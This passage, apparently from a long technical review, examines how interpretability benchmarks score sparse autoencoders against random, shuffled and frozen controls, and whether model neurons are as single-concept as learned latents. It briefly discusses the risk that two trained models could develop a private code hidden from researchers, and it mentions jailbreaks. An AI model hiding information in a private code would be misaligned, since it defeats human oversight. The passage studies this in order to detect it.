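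Still, the ranking of designs depends on how researchers plant the features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. When all the features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them and a BatchTopK one recovered three. When some were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43%, while the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. Korznikov and colleagues found no sign of TopK's advantage on real activations, and they think the artificial setting produced it.

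A benchmark's failure on planted data is more informative than its success. If a test ranks a perfect dictionary below imperfect ones on simple data, we need a special reason to expect it to work on complicated data. Sparse probing passed, but it tested for the same planted features that define MCC, so we should expect some agreement. In real datasets, people choose the concepts, which may not be the ones the model uses.

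### Shuffled and random dictionaries

Chanin made two damaged copies of a Gemma Scope autoencoder with about 16,000 latents. One has a shuffled decoder, so each latent fires at the right times but writes another latent's direction. The other has random weights, with a threshold that keeps the usual number of latents active. The table compares both with the original on a reduced version of the tests, using five latents for probing and ten for deletion.

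| Score | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| Spurious Correlation Removal | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Targeted Probe Perturbation | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The first three scores didn't change when Chanin shuffled the decoder, because they depend only on when a latent fires. They can't support any claim about what happens when someone adds or deletes a latent's direction. This includes sae-probes, the most reliable score in the audit. RAVEL and Spurious Correlation Removal both fell sharply, as they should. (Targeted Probe Perturbation fell too, but only by about one and a half times its own standard deviation.)

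The random copy scored worse than the original on every test, but its probing scores were still far above the 0.50 expected from guessing. On sparse probing, the random copy scored 0.744 and the original scored 0.858, which is about 45% of the way from the random copy's score to a perfect 1. The equivalent figure is 53% for sae-probes and 31% for automated interpretability. A reader who saw only the 0.858 would probably overestimate how much training contributed to it.

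### Dictionaries frozen near their starting point

Korznikov and colleagues used stronger controls, in which they freeze part of the dictionary at random values and train the rest. They trained these on Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents and 500 million tokens, in three versions:

- **Frozen decoder**: the decoder directions never change, while the encoder learns normally.
- **Soft-frozen decoder**: each decoder direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.
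- **Frozen encoder**: the encoder directions never change, so only the firing thresholds and the decoder can learn.

The idea for the soft-frozen version came from ordinary training, in which an autoencoder's reconstruction already explained 80% of the variance after 5% of the steps, although most decoder directions had barely moved. By the end of training, it explained 86%.

Here are the results for BatchTopK with 160 active latents. RAVEL is the overall score, and the middle columns give sparse probing accuracy.

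| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen dictionary scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, and the trained one scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their controls match trained autoencoders, and that passing the usual tests doesn't establish that a dictionary has learned meaningful features.

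It is too strong to say that the controls match trained dictionaries, because the headline comparison uses the best control for each test and no single control did well on all of them. The soft-frozen dictionary equalled the trained one on RAVEL but was 0.06 behind on probing with one latent. The frozen decoder was close on probing but far behind on RAVEL. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, the trained dictionary was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. With three runs per dictionary, a non-significant difference is poor evidence that two dictionaries are equal.

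On probing with one latent, the frozen decoder still achieved 87% of the trained dictionary's improvement over guessing. This weakens the case for using the score to show that a dictionary has found a model's real features.

The controls may be less random than they sound, though. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point $r$ can be written as

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,v$$

where $v$ is any direction at right angles to $r$. Training can choose $v$, so a soft-frozen latent can have a similarity of 0.6 to almost any concept's direction. Two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The main "starts with S" latent that Chanin and colleagues studied in Gemma 2 2B also had a similarity of about 0.6 to its probe, and it was a fairly good detector. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen direction has essentially no chance of coming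 within 0.8 of a given concept, which is true, but a useful latent may not need to.

One of the stricter limits tested, 0.95, allows a similarity of only about 0.31 to the concept. It lowered the RAVEL score from 0.728 to 0.681 and the score for probing with one latent from 0.659 to 0.637. These drops are small, so the freedom to move explains only part of the result.

A frozen decoder is also the wrong control for some of the tests. Probing and automated interpretability depend only on when latents fire, as the shuffled decoder results show, and the encoder was still trained in both decoder controls. The frozen encoder is a fairer comparison, and it falls further behind the trained dictionary. On probing with one latent, it achieved 62% of the trained dictionary's improvement over guessing. On automated interpretability, only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, while the trained dictionary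 averaged 0.90.

RAVEL has a different problem. At the later Gemma layer and in Llama, the trained dictionaries scored between 0.51 and 0.53 and the controls between 0.48 and 0.52, while an edit that does nothing scores about 0.50. The scores are close because none of the dictionaries could edit the facts cleanly, so these comparisons are a weak test of whether a good dictionary would score higher than the controls on RAVEL.

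### Autoencoders for untrained models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained autoencoders on them normally. In some versions they replaced all the model's weights with random numbers, and in another they kept only the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared, so "dog" had a different representation at each occurrence.

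They labelled 100 latents from each autoencoder and scored the labels by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. In the smallest model, the trained version scored somewhat higher. This fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, in which label scores separated trained from random single-layer models.

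The latents in trained and randomised models differed. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity in its top examples was spread over different tokens. A latent that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on four tokens has an entropy of 2. Entropy rose in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if the latents were becoming more abstract. It mostly stayed low in randomised models, where latents tended to fire on one word, such as "trainers", "small" or "tasks". High-entropy latents in randomised models usually had poor labels, but some in trained models had good labels.

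One explanation is that a random network preserves the structure of its input. Suppose the input is a sparse sum of concept directions, $x = Dz$, where $z$ lists which concepts are present and how strongly. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, which is a sparse sum of the same concepts along new directions. An autoencoder can correctly find those directions. The control supports this explanation, since scores collapsed once a word no longer had a consistent vector. Heap and colleagues discuss this possibility, and their small experiments also suggest that random networks can make their inputs look sparser than they were.

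I would therefore be wrong to call a latent for "papers" in a random model a false positive.

The feature does stand for a single concept, so it should pass a benchmark that tests only for monosemanticity. But a high label score doesn't show that the model learned the concept or computes anything with it.

A benchmark can test for learning by using concepts that can't be identified from any single token. Heap and colleagues point out that in the board-game study by Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, dictionaries for trained chess models captured far more of the game's structure than dictionaries for models with random weights. A concept such as "white knight on f3" depends on the whole sequence of moves, which probably explains why the dictionaries for random models captured less.

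### Which conclusions survive

Scores on Spurious Correlation Removal and Targeted Probe Perturbation also fell during training on Gemma, so the case against the two benchmarks doesn't rest on planted data alone. Results that depend on them should be re-examined. For example, Karvonen and colleagues found lower Spurious Correlation Removal scores in larger dictionaries, but this now adds little to the separate evidence for splitting and absorption. Higher Targeted Probe Perturbation scores are likewise weak evidence that rebalancing a Matryoshka autoencoder improves its latents, although sparse probing also improved.

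The controls support a narrower conclusion than the one Korznikov and colleagues draw. Trained dictionaries usually beat random ones, so training has an effect that the tests can detect. But a raw score of 0.72 or 0.90 is a poor measure of how large that effect is, because a control can score nearly as high. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three frozen versions alongside any new design and reporting the gap for each test separately. Each version took them about 12 hours to train on one graphics processor. Shuffling the decoder of a finished autoencoder needs no training, and it shows which scores don't depend on what each latent adds to the output.

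## Are learned features more single-concept than the model's own neurons?

A trained dictionary can be compared with random dictionaries or with the model's own neurons, which need no extra training. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because neurons seemed highly polysemantic, and they designed the early tests to check that the autoencoders' latents did better. For about three years the latents seemed clearly better, but work published in autumn 2026 has reopened the question.

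### The 2023 ratings

Bricken and colleagues compared latents and neurons in a language model with one layer and 512 neurons. They trained their main dictionary, which had 4,096 latents, to reconstruct the activations of those neurons. One of the researchers, Adam Jermyn, rated latents and neurons without knowing which was which. He scored each one out of 14, based on how confident he was in an explanation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted the unit's activations and its effect on the model's predictions.

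Polysemantic neurons often look monosemantic in their top examples, so Bricken and colleagues divided each unit's activation range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from all of them. Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The median interval for latents scored 12, and the researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

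Latents also did better than neurons on two automatic tests, which both used labels that Claude wrote for each unit. In the first, Claude used the labels to predict activations, and its predictions were much better for latents. In the second, it used them to pick out the tokens that a unit makes more likely to come next. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where guessing gives 50%. This difference is real but less dramatic than 12 against 0.

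Templeton and colleagues found the same in the much larger Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, 100 random latents were more interpretable and more specific than 100 random neurons. The team also read through 50 of each and found that the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts. However, the two came from different parts of the model, the neurons from the MLP layers (the layers that contain hidden units) and the latents from the residual stream. Latents also did better in the Jensen-Shannon comparison by Fereidouni and colleagues, but its "neurons" were single coordinates of the activations rather than hidden units.

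### The Arabic latent in detail

Average ratings don't show how well any one latent stands for its concept. For a few latents, including the one for Arabic script, Bricken and colleagues tested whether each has high precision and high recall, whether it affects the output as its label suggests, whether it is simply a neuron, and whether a similar latent appears in another model.

To label tokens automatically, they scored each piece of text $s$ by

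$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic script})}{P(s)}$$

The score is positive if the text is more likely in Arabic script than in the training data as a whole. Over 40 million tokens, the latent's activation had a correlation of 0.74 with this score (thresholded at zero), even though the latent misses the prefix "al-". Removing the latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic script, and holding the latent at its maximum made the model generate text that fitted the label.

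They also looked for a neuron that did the same job. Only one neuron had an Arabic example in its top 20, and it had just one. The neuron most correlated with the latent responded to a mixture of non-English languages. This check is worth making for any learned feature, because training can reproduce an existing neuron. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) concludes that many features in transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to imitate an MLP layer, are "neurons in disguise".

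Finally, they trained a dictionary on a second model that differed only in its random seed. The closest latent in that dictionary had a correlation of 0.91 with the original latent and also responded to Arabic script.

Together, these tests are strong evidence that this latent captures something no single neuron does. But Bricken and colleagues chose it partly because Arabic script is easy to define by its characters. They had no comparable formula for a concept such as fantasy games, so this example is weak evidence of how common such clean latents are.

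### Was polysemanticity misread?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. He had started the 2023 OpenAI project that labelled GPT-2's neurons and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure. His working hypothesis is now that most neurons in modern models can be understood.

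Part of Cammarata's evidence comes from InceptionV1, an early image model whose last layer seemed to be full of neurons that responded to arbitrary mixtures of concepts. He retrained it with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. If the network had mixed unrelated concepts because it had too few neurons, a change that added none should not have helped. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general, rather than neurons that combined unrelated things.

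He also re-examined a circuit that researchers had long cited as an example of superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons. He found that none of the later neurons used this combination, although they were supposed to recover the car from it.

His alternative explanation is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and then extends to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic.

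The image results are good evidence that something other than a shortage of neurons caused the mixtures in InceptionV1. They are weaker evidence about language models, for which Cammarata relies on preliminary audits. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In many recent models, a neuron multiplies two readings of its input $x$:

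$$a(x) = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$$

Here $g$ and $u$ are learned directions, and SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU. The neuron adds $a(x)\,w$ to the residual stream, where $w$ is a fixed direction. Because $u \cdot x$ can be negative, the neuron can write along either $w$ or its opposite, and the two may serve different functions.

Counting a neuron's two poles separately is reasonable, since an autoencoder's latent also has only one sign. But if 90% of poles have one main role, the share of neurons in which both poles do can be lower. It would be 81% if the poles were independent, and a neuron's two roles could still be unrelated.

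### Goodfire's tests of neurons

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has more systematic tests, run on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides its neurons into groups called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

The paper first examines which activations matter. Deleting the weakest 92.2% of expert neurons' activations on each forward pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd, so the paper's claims mainly concern those two extremes.

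Next, they grouped each neuron's firings by what the neuron was doing. They traced which earlier neurons drove a firing and which later neurons it affected, then clustered these small circuits into "modes". Two texts on different subjects can therefore belong to the same mode if the neuron does the same thing in both. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. One neuron, for example, had a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes.

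The analysis also includes random-direction baselines. This control is important because Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the top examples for arbitrary directions in BERT also shared a theme. If random mixtures of neurons had as few modes as individual neurons, the small number would reflect the clustering method and would not be a reason to prefer neurons.

Finally, research agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which Tigges and colleagues tested in three ways:

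- **Detection**: a judge used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time against random text.
- **Simulation**: they deleted the neuron, put back activations predicted from the description, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. It repaired 73% of what could be restored, in the range where the neuron fires strongly.
- **Input synthesis**: a model wrote texts from the description that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

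Simulation is probably the most informative of the three because it gives more weight to errors that affect the model, which a correlation between real and predicted activations would not do.

The detection result is less impressive than it sounds, because passages of random text are easy to rule out. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage in 100 of ordinary text, and the judge is right about 95% of the passages where it does and 95% of those where it doesn't. Only 16% of the passages where the judge predicts strong firing will then contain it.

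Input synthesis shows that a description captures something that activates the neuron. But like other tests that use text written from a description, it can't show what the description leaves out, such as the Colorado neuron's response to tornadoes.

### One job or several concepts?

Like other label scores, all three results can be good even for a neuron that responds to several things. The claim that most neurons have one job therefore depends on how the researchers count jobs. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that whether a neuron counts as monosemantic can depend on what one considers a single concept. They treat the neuron's computational role as the main question and the similarity of the texts as secondary.

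In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) also judge neurons by what they contribute to the output. They describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The table shows how this neuron and two of Cammarata's examples would fare under different definitions.

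| What activates the neuron | Counted by subject or wording | Counted by role |
|---|---|---|
| A password-cracking tool; the author of a Gospel | Two unrelated concepts | One: it adds "John" |
| "iy"; "diy"; "do it yourself" | Two or three patterns | One pattern with offshoots |
| The Titanic; other texts where "boat" comes next | A ship and seemingly unrelated texts | Largely one: it anticipates "boat" |

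Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is compatible with the 2023 finding that neurons fire on unrelated inputs, because a neuron can do that, as the John neuron does, without contributing two unrelated concepts at once.

Which definition is better depends on the use. Someone who monitored for password cracking with the John neuron would get false alarms from Bible study, so for that purpose it is polysemantic. The mix of concepts would matter less to someone who wanted to stop the model from writing "John". Practical results so far are mixed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons in open models generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.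 Steering with the neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods.

The threshold for weak activations also changes the count. Cammarata notes that including them tends to add related subjects, such as MAGA hats for a neuron about Donald Trump. He regards the 90% as a rough indication and doesn't think much depends on the exact number. That is fair for his broader argument, but a figure this rough can't serve as a benchmark score to compare with one for latents.

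### Do the texts decide the answer?

The pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026) replied to both Goodfire works on November 14, 2026, in the LessWrong forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. The post argues that the choice of texts largely determines how interpretable a model looks. One purpose of interpretability is to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so good descriptions of neurons on familiar text may not help much. The post proposes testing those descriptions on gibberish, strange tokens that cause glitches, system prompts, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards), and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt.

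The reply contains no experiments, but Bolukbasi and colleagues and van der Ben and colleagues compared text collections, and their comparisons support its premise. Goodfire's input synthesis is a partial answer because the descriptions led to texts outside the range of the 10-billion-token corpus. But those texts were written to activate the neuron, so they don't show what else might activate it in a jailbreak.

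Goodfire's sparsity result also depends on which model and which neurons one counts. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token if their loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Spread over the largest model's 62 layers, that is about 4,600 neurons per layer, while a typical sparse autoencoder has 20 to 200 active latents. (The two would be strictly comparable only at the same rise in loss.)

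This seems to conflict with Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), who found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features. But they were tracing circuits, and a model may use few neurons for one task even if it uses many to predict text in general.

Tigges and colleagues' figure of 92.2% of active neurons deleted also excludes one expert that is active on every token. With that expert included, inneratom-ai calculates that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule, not 7.8%.

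Neurons in a mixture-of-experts model can also look more selective than they are, because each expert processes only the tokens that the router sends to it. If a router sent mostly legal text to one expert, a neuron there could look like a detector of legal text even if it didn't distinguish legal text from other text. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. Nobody has yet run this check on the model that Goodfire studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

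### What a fair comparison needs

The 2023 and 2026 results don't directly contradict each other, because they differ in the model, the texts, the range of activations and the definition of a concept. Researchers would have to hold all of these fixed to find out whether latents are more monosemantic than neurons.

To compare learned features with neurons, a benchmark would first need to test both on the same texts and at the same place in the model. This is possible with a dictionary trained on an MLP layer's activations, like the one Bricken and colleagues used. In a mixture-of-experts model, the benchmark should also test the features only on tokens that reach the expert whose neurons are being compared.

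The concept set and the definition of a match should also be the same for neurons and latents. If "do it yourself" counts as an offshoot of "iy" for a neuron, the same rule should apply to a latent with a similar history. Both should be labeled with equal effort, since an agent that runs experiments will probably write better descriptions than a language model that reads 40 excerpts once.

The choice of activation threshold alone can determine whether a latent looks more single-concept than a neuron. Suppose a concept is present in 1,000 of 100,000 tokens, and a neuron's activation is above zero on 50,000 tokens, including all 1,000 with the concept. If any positive value counts as firing, the neuron's precision is 0.02. But if only the 1,000 tokens with the highest activations count, and 800 of them have the concept, its precision is 0.80. A latent that fires on only 1,000 tokens, 800 of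 them with the concept, also has a precision of 0.80. The latent is therefore 40 times more precise than the neuron at the zero threshold, but equally precise when the neuron's threshold is raised to keep only its top 1,000 tokens.

Counting every positive activation makes neurons look less single-concept than they are if weak activations barely affect the output, but comparing only a neuron's strongest activations with all of a latent's makes neurons look too single-concept. Comparing neurons and latents at several matched firing rates, and reporting the effect of deleting activations below the cutoff, would avoid both problems.

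Finally, both must be measured with the same statistic. Bricken and colleagues report that their main dictionary recovered 79% of the MLP layer's contribution to the model's predictions, which can't be compared with Goodfire's 2.9% rise in total loss. For example, if a model's loss is 2.00 with its MLP layers and 3.00 without them, a 2.9% rise is 0.058, or 5.8% of the layers' contribution. Recovering 79% of that contribution would raise the loss by 0.21, or 10.5%.

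Without such a comparison, the evidence suggests that latents are more likely than neurons to fire on a single subject, at least in the models that studies tested in 2023 and 2024. Goodfire's results are good evidence that neurons are much easier to describe than those studies suggested, but they don't show that neurons are as monosemantic as latents.

### Describing a whole activation in words

A different approach avoids the choice between neurons and latents. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe a whole activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. If $h$ is the activation, $z$ is the text that the first model writes and $R(z)$ is the reconstruction, training minimises the average of

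$$\|h - R(z)\|^2$$

The models first learn from summaries written by Claude, after which they explain about 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning then raises this to between 60% and 80%. A sparse autoencoder has to build every activation from a fixed list of latents that each need a label. With this method, a description can combine concepts freely, so nobody has to decide whether "blue square" is one unit or two.

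The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't require the text to be true, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

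They also edited descriptions to test whether the model's behaviour would change to match. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet in which the natural rhyme was "rabbit". They replaced the rabbit with a mouse in the description, rebuilt the activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

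However, a substantial share of the claims in the descriptions are false, and this share didn't fall with training. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentions. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred across several tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to tell whether a particular claim was true.

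Concept-first benchmarks could measure this problem. A researcher could take texts with known concepts, record whether each description mentions a given concept, and calculate precision and recall as they would for a latent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran related tests, using facts that can be inferred from the context, such as a user's occupation. They point out that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all of these tests, so a good score doesn't show that the descriptions reveal anything beyond the text.

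Tests of single features also remain necessary, because a free-form description doesn't provide a fixed unit to monitor or turn down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used latents to check a description. In one case, Claude ignored a tool's wrong answer of 492 and reported 491. The descriptions suggested it had worked out the answer beforehand, and a latent labelled "ends with 91" was active while it read the problem. This activity confirms the explanation only if the latent really responds to numbers ending in 91.
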